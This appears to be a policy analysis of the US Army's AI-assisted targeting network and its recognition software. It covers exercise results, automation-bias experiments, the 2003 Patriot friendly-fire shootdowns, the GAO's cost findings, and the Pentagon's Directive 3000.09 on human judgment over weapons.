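Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) describes how a division handles a target under the older process. A strike cell, which combines intelligence and artillery staff, vets the target by hand. The staff who manage the airspace then choose a type of weapon. If they choose artillery, another group picks the unit that is best placed and has the most ammunition, and the order goes to the cell that directs that unit's guns.

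With four handovers, the target may drive away before anyone fires. Only the strike cell has the job of vetting the target. The people choosing a weapon or a battery are thinking about airspace and ammunition, and will mostly take the label as given. So the Army could automate much of the later work without losing much protection against mistakes, as long as somebody still does the vetting well.

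### One gun in September

The division began with the artillery software. During Ivy Sting 1, in September 2025, an observer on a hill sent a target through the network to a howitzer. The crew used the new Artillery Execution Suite, which the Army wants to replace a system that entered service in 1995. In rehearsals, according to Breaking Defense, soldiers spent more than two hours fixing a problem with how the old system counts days. The new one was ready before the crew had dug in the gun.

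That gain came from equipment connecting without trouble and had little to do with AI. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2* adds that Palantir software turned locations into targets and allocated resources to each one. Software can propose a weapon at this step, but the exercise hardly tested that because only one gun was available.

Accounts of the exercise also differ on its size, though the sources may be counting different things. Defence Industry Europe reports 26 live missions, while Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, later described it as one gun firing one round.

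### Recognising a wreck

For Ivy Sting 2, the division added two more guns and software to recognise targets in drone video. Its soldiers and the companies' engineers spent a week training the models on what Ellis called "hulks", old vehicles the Army uses for target practice. ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025), a release from Anduril, the defence company that leads the prototype, describes the fire mission that followed. A Ghost-X drone streamed video of the range. Models trained on a platform from the AI company Striveworks classified an object as a T-72 tank, and another Striveworks program, Sky Saber, designated it as hostile. The network sent the result to the soldiers coordinating the artillery, who reviewed it and decided to strike. After the shells landed, the same models compared before-and-after pictures to check for a hit.

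In the press call transcript *Next Generation Command and Control* (U.S. Army, 2025), Ellis said that identifying the tank "generates the fire mission". He probably meant that the software drafted the order and soldiers released it, which would keep a human in the loop. He also said that the software leaves some cases for a person to decide, and that when it reports high confidence, a person then looks at the result. It is unclear whether that person watched the drone's video or saw only a label, a location and a confidence score. Someone who saw only those could not have independently spotted a wrong label.

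Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025) reports that the system was good at identifying one target, and that the next challenge was to add more targets for it to tell apart. Ellis expected the system to make the division faster but could not say by how much.

Even the success with one target is weaker evidence than it sounds. The division had just trained the models on wrecks in the same impact area, so the test hardly involved unfamiliar terrain, which can badly reduce the accuracy of recognition software. The short training time is encouraging, though. If soldiers can retrain a model in a week with pictures from their own drones, they could adapt it to a new landscape soon after arriving, provided somebody labels the pictures correctly.

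Software trained to label wrecks as tanks may also propose fire missions against vehicles that have already been destroyed, which are common on battlefields. Telling a working tank from a wreck takes other evidence, such as a warm engine or fresh tracks on the ground.

Classifying a recognised T-72 as hostile was just as easy on the range, because every tank in the impact area was a target. Anduril does not explain how Sky Saber decides that a tank is hostile. If it relies on the model of tank, it would fail to distinguish friendly tanks from hostile ones wherever both sides use the same model.

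### What the later exercises added

The division greatly expanded the network over the following months. Breaking Defense's *Army and Marine Corps successfully shared fire mission data at recent exercise* (2026) describes an Army howitzer firing at a target supplied by the Marine Corps in February 2026. Anduril (2026) reports that in Ivy Sting 5 it connected main battle tanks and Stryker vehicles without replacing their computers. Vehicles on the network can automatically share target tracks, which are running records of an object's position. By then the network had more than 65 nodes and 25 data feeds.

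The division's largest rehearsal, Ivy Mass, followed in May. In *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*, Bailey and Walker (2026) write that all forward observers, the soldiers who find targets for the artillery, had a device linked to the division. Algorithms sorted the incoming data and sent it to a shared map and the artillery software. A fire support officer then sent the mission to the guns. Commanders also used aided target recognition more widely, but Bailey and Walker give no results for it.

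The series ended in July with Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin, California, after which the Army declared the network ready for more units. Ellis called it "functional but not optimized" in U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The Army announced that the network lets soldiers attack more targets in less time, but gave no figures for either. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the network, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup.

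The Army had enough staff at Fort Irwin to measure more than speed. Borgeson (2026), in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, reports that more than 100 assessors recorded results while simulators added forces to the live ones. The simulators mainly produced messages to create realistic traffic, which is a good way to test whether a network can handle that traffic. It doesn't test recognition, because a message about a simulated tank can arrive already correctly labelled. An officer quoted by Lee (2026), in *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6*, said the aim was to evaluate how quickly data moves and how that helps commanders.

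The companies were also changing the software throughout, often in response to soldiers' comments, so a recognition result from November would not necessarily apply to the version soldiers used in July.

### Three minutes instead of two or three hours

Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News (2026) that during African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco, his colleagues took three minutes to make a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. They worked in an operations centre in Agadir, hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield, and used Maven, a Pentagon system that uses AI to sort battlefield data and suggest priorities. A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike.

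On those figures, the decision was 40 to 60 times as fast. But this is one officer's account of one decision, and the time for the older method is his estimate of what "might" have happened. A fair comparison would give the same targets to two teams, one with Maven and one without, and measure their errors as well as their speed.

Speed can still make a strike more accurate in one respect, because targets often move after they are located. Forces in Ukraine have to move within seven or eight minutes to avoid coming under fire, according to Breaking Defense. A gun that moves that often may still be in place three minutes after it is located, but it will be gone after two hours.

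As with ATLAS, a faster process creates pressure to spend less time checking. If the person who approves the target needs two minutes to examine the evidence, that check takes up less than 2 per cent of a two-hour process but two-thirds of a three-minute one, so it becomes the obvious step to cut. Leonguerrero said that systems already exist that can save more time by firing without a human in the loop.

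Other popular figures also measure how much work the staff got through, not how many of the targets were correct. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had needed 2,000 in 2003. In AFCEA (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says Army instructors teach a staff cell to expect 13 or 14 targets a day, whereas Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, had "more than 1,000 a day". But he then gives the total as 13,000 in 38 days, which is about 340 a day.

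### Agreement with analysts

A figure from Dynamic Front, a NATO artillery exercise held in Europe in early 2026, seems closer to a measure of accuracy. In a press briefing transcribed in *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter* (Wright, 2026), Colonel Jeff Pickler said that his unit was developing software to process targets and wanted it to agree with a room of analysts 90 to 95 per cent of the time. This was a goal, and Pickler gave no result. People were still checking the software's work at several steps, but he hoped to fully automate many of the processes by the next year's exercise.

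Software can agree with analysts on most targets and still have a serious fault. Suppose analysts examine 100 proposed targets and correctly approve 95 and reject five. Software that approved all 100 would agree with them 95 per cent of the time, the top of Pickler's range, even though the five it wrongly approved might be ambulances. To expose this fault, the Army would need to report separately how many bad targets the software rejected and how many good ones it missed.

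The analysts can be wrong too. They and the software may both mistake a lorry for a missile launcher when working from the same blurred drone picture, and the error will count as agreement. Only a test in which somebody knows what was there, such as one on a range, can measure accuracy.

Pickler's reason for automating is volume. His command expects to handle 1,500 targets a day in a large war, or about one every 58 seconds, which he called "beyond the human scope". He is surely right about searching all the sensor data, but a large headquarters could staff the final check. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each target, 1,500 would take 250 hours a day, the work of about 31 people on eight-hour shifts. At 95 per cent agreement, the software would differ from the analysts on 75 targets a day, and without a human check nobody would know which ones.

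### How a wrong label gathers support

A wrong label can do more damage on a network than on a single vehicle, because other systems repeat it. Suppose a program labels a combine harvester in a drone's video as a T-72, and another program therefore marks it as hostile. A red tank symbol appears on the shared map. A nearby commander notices the symbol, sees a large dark shape behind a hedge and reports a tank. Without the symbol, the commander might have reported an unknown vehicle. An officer who looks for supporting evidence will then find a classification, a hostile designation, a map entry and a crew's report, all of which depend at least partly on one mistake. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting.

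A single report from recognition software can be misleading, even when its error rates are low. Suppose one in ten of the objects it examines is a tank, and it reports a tank for 95 per cent of the tanks and 5 per cent of the other objects. Before any report, the odds that an object is a tank are 1 to 9. A report multiplies them by 19 (95 divided by 5), giving 19 to 9, or a probability of about 68 per cent. If a separate sensor with the same error rates also reports a tank, and its errors are unrelated to the software's, the odds rise to 361 to 9, or a probability of about 98 per cent.

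If the second report only repeats the first, it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 68 per cent. But software that treats the two as independent will still show 98 per cent. An officer would probably trust that figure, although nearly a third of such targets would not be tanks. If two drones run the same model, the probability is somewhere between the two figures, because both drones may mistake the harvester for a tank for the same reason.

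A weakness of Ivy Sting 2 was that the same models were used to find the tank and to assess whether the artillery had hit it. If the models mistake a harvester for a tank, they may well record a successful hit on a tank afterwards. Anduril says soldiers reviewed the results, but a count of successful strikes based on such records would not reveal misidentified targets. No published account of the exercises mentions such an error or a test designed to find one.

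The main remedy is to label every report with the original sensor and the time of observation. Matching software could then count observations instead of messages, and the officer would see that his four pieces of evidence came from one drone six minutes ago. Any program that summarises the reports would have to keep these labels. (CBS News' sources say that Maven's users question it in plain English through Anthropic's Claude.) A different sensor, or at least a different model, should also check the result of the strike.

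A corrected label needs to reach everyone who received the wrong one, which is difficult when units lose contact. Jackson (2026), in *4ID Forges the Future of War*, describes a cavalry squadron that kept working while simulated jamming cut it off from the division's cloud, then resumed exchanging data with headquarters when the link returned. A squadron cut off this way may miss a correction, and unless the software compares the times of the reports, reconnecting could put the old label back on everyone's map.

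### What the network will cost

GAO's *Army Modernization* (August 2026) credited the Army with listening to soldiers and staying flexible about technology, but found that the Army could not tell whether it could afford the network or deliver it on time. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. It had no detailed schedule of which units would get the equipment after 2027, and no estimate of the effort's total lifetime cost.

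The Army requested about $3.3 billion for fiscal year 2026. It estimates the cost of equipping the 4th Infantry Division at over $1 billion. At that price, equipping 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion, excluding upkeep, and officials expect armoured divisions to cost more than airborne ones. GAO recommended a preliminary lifetime cost estimate and a schedule naming the units to be equipped each year, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

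GAO did not assess whether the recognition software works. It cites an Army evaluation of an Ivy Sting exercise in early 2026, which found "advancements" in AI applications and reported that the communications worked, though the exercise did not fully stress them. The missing cost estimate matters for recognition because models need new training and testing for as long as the Army uses them. About 4 per cent of the 2026 request was for the data layer, which is to provide AI services among other things, and nearly 90 per cent was for communications, computers and other infrastructure.

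### Who can see and change the data

In September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official, wrote an internal memo about security in an early version of the network. According to Reuters (2025), Chiulli warned that the Army could not control who saw which data, monitor what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. These faults are serious in a targeting network because an intruder who can alter a location or label unnoticed can influence where the guns fire.

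Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and that it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir denied that anyone had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army said it had reduced several of the risks.

By the exercise at Fort Irwin, the Army could describe its security measures more fully. Officials told Axios that they scan and review every application before it joins the network and keep scanning it afterwards. In recent tests, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether somebody had compromised it. Axios does not report what they found. A team playing the enemy also attacked the network during Ivy Mass, but the Army seems not to have published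 how far it got, so outsiders cannot verify most of the improvement.

Security checks of this kind look for intruders and unsafe code. A recognition program could pass them and still label a harvester as a tank, and a secure network would deliver that wrong report to the artillery unchanged.

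## Patriot, 2003: when operators accept a wrong classification

In two well-documented cases during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, soldiers operating the US Army's Patriot air-defence system acted on a computer's wrong classification. Patriot batteries, each made up of a radar, a computer and missile launchers, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Both times, the soldiers' displays showed an incoming enemy missile that did not exist. Patriot's software followed rules written by engineers, whereas ATLAS and similar programs learn from labelled images, so the two kinds of software go wrong for different reasons. With both, the person at the screen still has to decide whether to believe the label.

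### The Tornado and the missing reply

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a new symbol appeared on its display. The symbol indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The battery queried the object electronically and got no reply, and the crew fired.

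That query is part of identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a friendly aircraft's equipment automatically answers a coded radio signal. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The Patriot software treated the missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. A friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter also fails to reply, so the missing reply showed only that the Tornado had not been confirmed as friendly. A tank commander who must positively identify a target as hostile could not fire on that evidence alone.

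The software also classified objects by their flight path. Engineers had written broad criteria to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its airfield met them. The software applied the criteria correctly, but the board thought those used in Kuwait should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on identifying false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had held its fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew's training discouraged waiting, and if the target had been a real missile, waiting might have killed them.

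The crew also had little outside help. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a US investigation found the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within its procedures and rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. These findings are more worrying than a finding of carelessness would be, because another crew following the same rules would probably have fired too.

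The board made 12 recommendations. Those in the published summary include research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and closer coordination between airspace planners and users. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should work for every type of failure. These are sensible changes on the British side. Patriot's criteria and training were for the Americans to change, and the board asked British liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did.

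### The F/A-18 and the order to make launchers ready

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began studying Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the laboratory's review of the shootdowns. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two operating modes: semi-automatic, with a human in the loop, and automatic, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it.

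The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older system for shooting down nuclear missiles, whose designers could accept a high risk of mistakes. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use this mode. It began using the mode in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through every step of an interception. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on automatic mode. An investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

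After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had units leave automatic mode on but put their launchers on standby, which gave people a chance to check again before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker locked onto Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18.

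In Hawley's account, the officer did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in, and removed the last block on an engagement that the software had already prepared. Nobody made a separate decision to shoot. Automation bias may explain why the Army trusted the automatic mode, but the immediate error was confusion about what a command would do.

The official findings put more of the blame on the soldiers. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that military investigators found two batteries had misidentified the jet as a missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The summary they released gave no details. Hawley thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do and that a reprimand proposed for the officer was unwarranted. Both accounts could be partly right, if soldiers had learned through training and habit to work in ways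 the written procedures did not allow.

In a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a television journalist who was with a Patriot battery described its operators seeing spurious ballistic missiles on their screens and wondering whether they were real. Such doubt is useful only if the crew has a quick way to check and has been trained to use it.

### More control for the operators

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified three weaknesses behind the shootdowns. IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Air-defence systems shared much less information than people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

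This arrangement suits a heavy missile attack, when most objects approaching the battery are hostile. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a low rate, one in 20,500. But Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, counts only 11 Patriot engagements by US units, so 18 per cent of them hit friendly aircraft. The two rates differ so much because real targets were rare, as with the false alarms in the ATLAS example.

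The panel recommended repairing IFF, setting up protected corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more oversight of the system's major actions. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement. With that setting, the order to ready the launchers would not have caused a missile to launch at the F/A-18. The setting would probably not have saved the Tornado, because according to the British account, the crew that shot it down had chosen to fire.

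Better training matters more in the Tornado case. Trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become substantially longer. He also doubts that people can reliably supervise a nearly autonomous system, because they have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens. In his experience, developers claim "positive human control" even when that means little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

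### What applies to a tank crew

Hawley argues in *Controlling armed robots* that Patriot's core problem was "brittleness", meaning that its software could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases, and that poor crew training made this worse. He expects the same problem in other armed systems. A recognition program with a fixed list of vehicles is brittle in much the same way when a vehicle isn't on the list.

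One advantage of rule-based software is that people can read its rules. An engineer could have noticed in advance that a descending jet with broken IFF met Patriot's criteria, and narrowed them. Nobody can read such a rule in the millions of numbers inside a trained image classifier, so engineers have to find its mistakes by testing. However, the classifier can use far more detail than a flight path and a missing IFF reply.

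A tank gunner with a working sight also has a better chance of catching a mistake than the Patriot crew, which had only a symbol on a screen. The Tornado case is therefore less relevant to the gunner than to an artillery officer who receives only a label and a location.

Armoured vehicle crews face almost the same training and communications problems. An army that rewards crews for fast engagements and never makes them practise with wrong labels will teach them to accept labels. A vehicle that has lost its radio link may show a friendly tank as unknown because the tank's position report never arrived. As the F/A-18 shootdown showed, crews also need to know exactly what each command does, especially if one setting makes the weapon ready and another lets it fire without further approval.

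### Experiments with aircraft silhouettes

Automation bias causes errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong alert, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no alert came. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that the bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system, which is the purpose of putting a human in the loop. Accident investigations can't show how common automation bias is, because investigators study the cases that went wrong and hear little about the wrong labels that crews caught.

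Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. In each of ten test rounds, they then had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After answering, they usually received advice from an adviser described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied whether they called the adviser extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

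People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people too confident in AI. People who had got all five practice rounds wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who had got all five right.

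These figures measure how much people relied on advice, and only some of that reliance was bias, because the figures also count changes from a wrong answer to a right one. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, hardly better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answers to those of a well-tested program. Among people who did badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased, so those with more background were apparently better at judging when to accept advice.

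### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, researchers gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and the comparison group did so in 143 of 1,592 (9 per cent).

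Those totals include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the paper's statistical model gives rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against the public's 52 per cent, but the difference in rates remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

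The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and calls this algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and AI advice should have appeared in four-ninths of them, or about 524. The paper's total of 516 seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even when the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept his answer after receiving correct advice would be counted as having rejected it.

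It is also hard to know how much of the cadets' advantage came from their training. They took the test three years after the public did, and chatbots became popular in between. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets took part. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thinks it shows what training could achieve.

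Neither experiment closely resembled working in a tank. Participants gave their own answer before seeing any advice, whereas the Patriot crew saw the missile symbol first, and ATLAS adds an object to its list before the gunner has studied the object. People may be more willing to defend an answer they have already given than to question a label they have just received. The design also could not measure errors of omission, such as failing to notice a tank that the software left off its list.

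The advice was also wrong about half the time, while an army would buy only a program that was usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The rates from West Point may therefore understate automation bias with a good recognition program. On the other hand, a soldier might check more carefully when a wrong answer could kill someone than when answering a survey.

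Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The Army's unpublished scores from the ATLAS simulator could add evidence from serving tank crews.

### Crews also make mistakes without software

Soldiers also misidentify targets without a machine's help. The British Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* lists a case from 25 March 2003, two days after the loss of the Tornado, in which one Challenger 2 tank fired on another outside Basra, killing two soldiers and wounding two. Three days later, an American A-10 attack aircraft mistakenly hit a British combat vehicle, killing one soldier and wounding four.

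A recognition program that could identify a Challenger 2 by its shape might have made the first tank's crew hesitate, but one that couldn't might have labelled the other tank as a T-72 and made them more certain. Recognition would probably have helped less at An Nasiriyah on 23 March, where an A-10 fired on US Marines. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) reports that investigators blamed factors including poor communications between units and a changed battle plan. They found that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had.

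People can also reject a machine's answer when it is right. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted its own wrong judgment. Crews therefore need to know when software is likely to be wrong, and teaching them to distrust it in general would be a mistake.

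Patriot's performance against Iraqi missiles is a strong argument for automating defence against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged that eight of the nine interceptions had succeeded and that the ninth probably had, and none of those missiles killed anyone in the coalition. Crews could not have done this by hand. A tank gunner, however, can usually aim and fire without recognition software, so the case for the software depends on evidence that it improves on what the gunner already does.

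### Testing the person, the software and both together

A fair comparison would use the same scenes to test a crew alone, the software alone, and a crew using the software. The first two results aren't enough to predict the third, because it also depends on which of the software's mistakes the crew catches and which of its correct labels the crew changes.

Let *m* be the software's error rate, *a* the share of its wrong labels that the crew accepts, and *r* the share of its right labels that the crew rejects. If the crew always finds the right label after rejecting a wrong one, the combined error rate of software and crew is *ma* + (1 − *m*)*r*. The table applies this formula to invented numbers, with *r* fixed at 4 per cent.

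| Who identifies the vehicle | Errors in familiar terrain | Errors in unfamiliar terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Crew alone | 15% | 15% |
| Software alone | 5% | 20% |
| Crew and software, crew accepts 60% of wrong labels | 6.8% | 15.2% |
| Crew and software, crew accepts 20% of wrong labels | 4.8% | 7.2% |

In familiar terrain, the trusting crew makes fewer than half as many errors as it would without the software, and careful checking improves accuracy by only two more percentage points. In unfamiliar terrain, the trusting crew would do slightly better without the software, and careful checking cuts its errors by more than half. A trial on a range where the software works well would therefore make careful checking seem not worth the time.

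In practice, too, the combination can perform worse than the person alone. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, by researchers who have run such studies since 2020, reports that access to AI tools can make people perform much worse in safety-critical settings. BAE's statement that the human-machine team "always wins" would be more convincing if the company also gave all three error rates.

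The Army would also need to count missed enemy tanks separately from shots at friendly or civilian vehicles, and to record how long each decision took. Counting the targets that the software missed and the crew then failed to find would measure errors of omission, which the silhouette experiments could not measure.

Such a trial needs many crews if the software is good. If it mislabels 2 per cent of vehicles and each crew sees 100, each crew sees two wrong labels, and the Army would need 100 crews to observe 200. Planting extra mistakes would reduce the number of crews needed, but crews who see a mistake every few minutes will probably become more suspicious than they would be in service. A sensible compromise would be to plant many mistakes for some crews and very few for others, and to measure how much less carefully the second group checks.

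## US rules on human judgment and the GAO's review of ten AI projects

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, requires realistic tests of any weapon that searches for, tracks or attacks targets partly by itself. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, and it exempts most crewed vehicles with recognition software from its strictest review. The responsible-AI tenets, a looser set of guidelines, cover military AI in general. In October 2026 the GAO, the congressional auditor, reported how ten projects were applying the tenets.

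### What counts as appropriate judgment

The current edition of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", but it permits weapons that choose their own targets, so the phrase can't mean that a person must approve each target. A commander can exercise the judgment beforehand, by deciding whether to switch a weapon on, where, and for how long.

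This flexibility suits active protection systems, which have to act faster than a person can, but it also makes it hard to say what would break the rule. The directive sets no minimum time and no maximum error rate, so it is unclear whether a commander with two seconds and one label to go on is exercising an appropriate level of judgment. The directive makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing work on minimum reliability thresholds, but gives no figures for them.

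The requirements for a weapon's controls are more concrete. The controls must show operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform, what state the system is in, and how to switch its functions on and off. Such controls might have helped the officer whose order to ready the Patriot launchers led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003.

The armed services must also monitor each system, even one that never chooses its own targets, for changes in its design or surroundings that require more testing. This may be the directive's most useful rule for recognition software, because error rates measured in Texas can be badly wrong in another country.

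### Who selects the target

The directive classifies a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon that fires unless a person stops it is therefore autonomous, even if that person is watching closely. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find and identify possible targets, point them out, time the shot and guide the round, provided the operator keeps control of the selection.

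An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank doesn't count as a group. The gun that Bruce Jette described in 2019, which would fire at five displayed targets after one approval, could therefore be semi-autonomous. A gun set to fire at any T-72 in a valley would be autonomous, because its software would determine which objects were T-72s, including any that arrived after the gun was set. This distinction is sensible, but the directive does not require the person approving a group to have looked at each vehicle in it.

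It also leaves room for a tank that proposes a single target and waits for someone to press a button, as a Russian official once promised for the Armata. The Pentagon could argue that the person selects the target by approving it. Under Maaike Verbruggen's stricter view, the software would already have selected it.

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change in the algorithms, the intended targets or the place of use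 requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process if the military need is urgent.

Semi-autonomous weapons without an autonomous mode don't need this review. Autonomous weapons that defend a crewed vehicle or a base against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if they select only equipment as targets and an operator supervises them. The table applies these rules to functions on and around armoured vehicles, though the Pentagon might classify some of them differently.

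| Function | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The gunner picks a target from the software's list and fires | Semi-autonomous | No |
| One approval covers five vehicles shown on the screen | Semi-autonomous, if they form a discrete group | No |
| The gun fires at any T-72 it finds in a set area | Autonomous | Yes |
| An active protection system stops incoming rockets under the crew's supervision | Autonomous | No, because it defends a crewed vehicle |
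| The gun shoots at attacking drones unless the crew stops it | Autonomous | No, for the same reason |
| Network software labels a tank and drafts an artillery mission | Possibly not a weapon system at all | No |

An Abrams with ATLAS would not need senior review because its gunner selects the targets. Having a crew on board would matter only for the defensive exemption. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and Pentagon officials are supposed to document why an exemption applies.

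The defensive exemption is reasonable when the incoming object is a rocket or a drone. However, Patriot's automatic mode, which fired on the F/A-18, would probably also qualify. The software had registered a ballistic missile, which is equipment, but the interceptor hit a jet and killed its pilot. The exemption's safety therefore depends on how well the software can distinguish a missile or small drone from something with a crew.

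The last row of the table shows a larger gap. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so it may not cover the software that marked a wreck as a hostile T-72 at Fort Carson, even though soldiers fired howitzers based on that label. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House proposal for rules on AI that supports targeting decisions. The House approach seems better, because the danger comes from what people do with the label. If the Pentagon treated every shared map as a weapon, its reviewers would spend much of their time on software that has little influence on a strike.

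### The update ordered in June 2026

The 2023 edition added a flow chart and a working group to help officials apply the policy. According to Breaking Defense, it imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. The 2023 edition still seems to be the latest the Pentagon has published.

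Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the order as one sign that the administration was becoming more careful about AI. The memorandum holds commanders accountable at every level and calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), however, was more worried about the deadline. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, he asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

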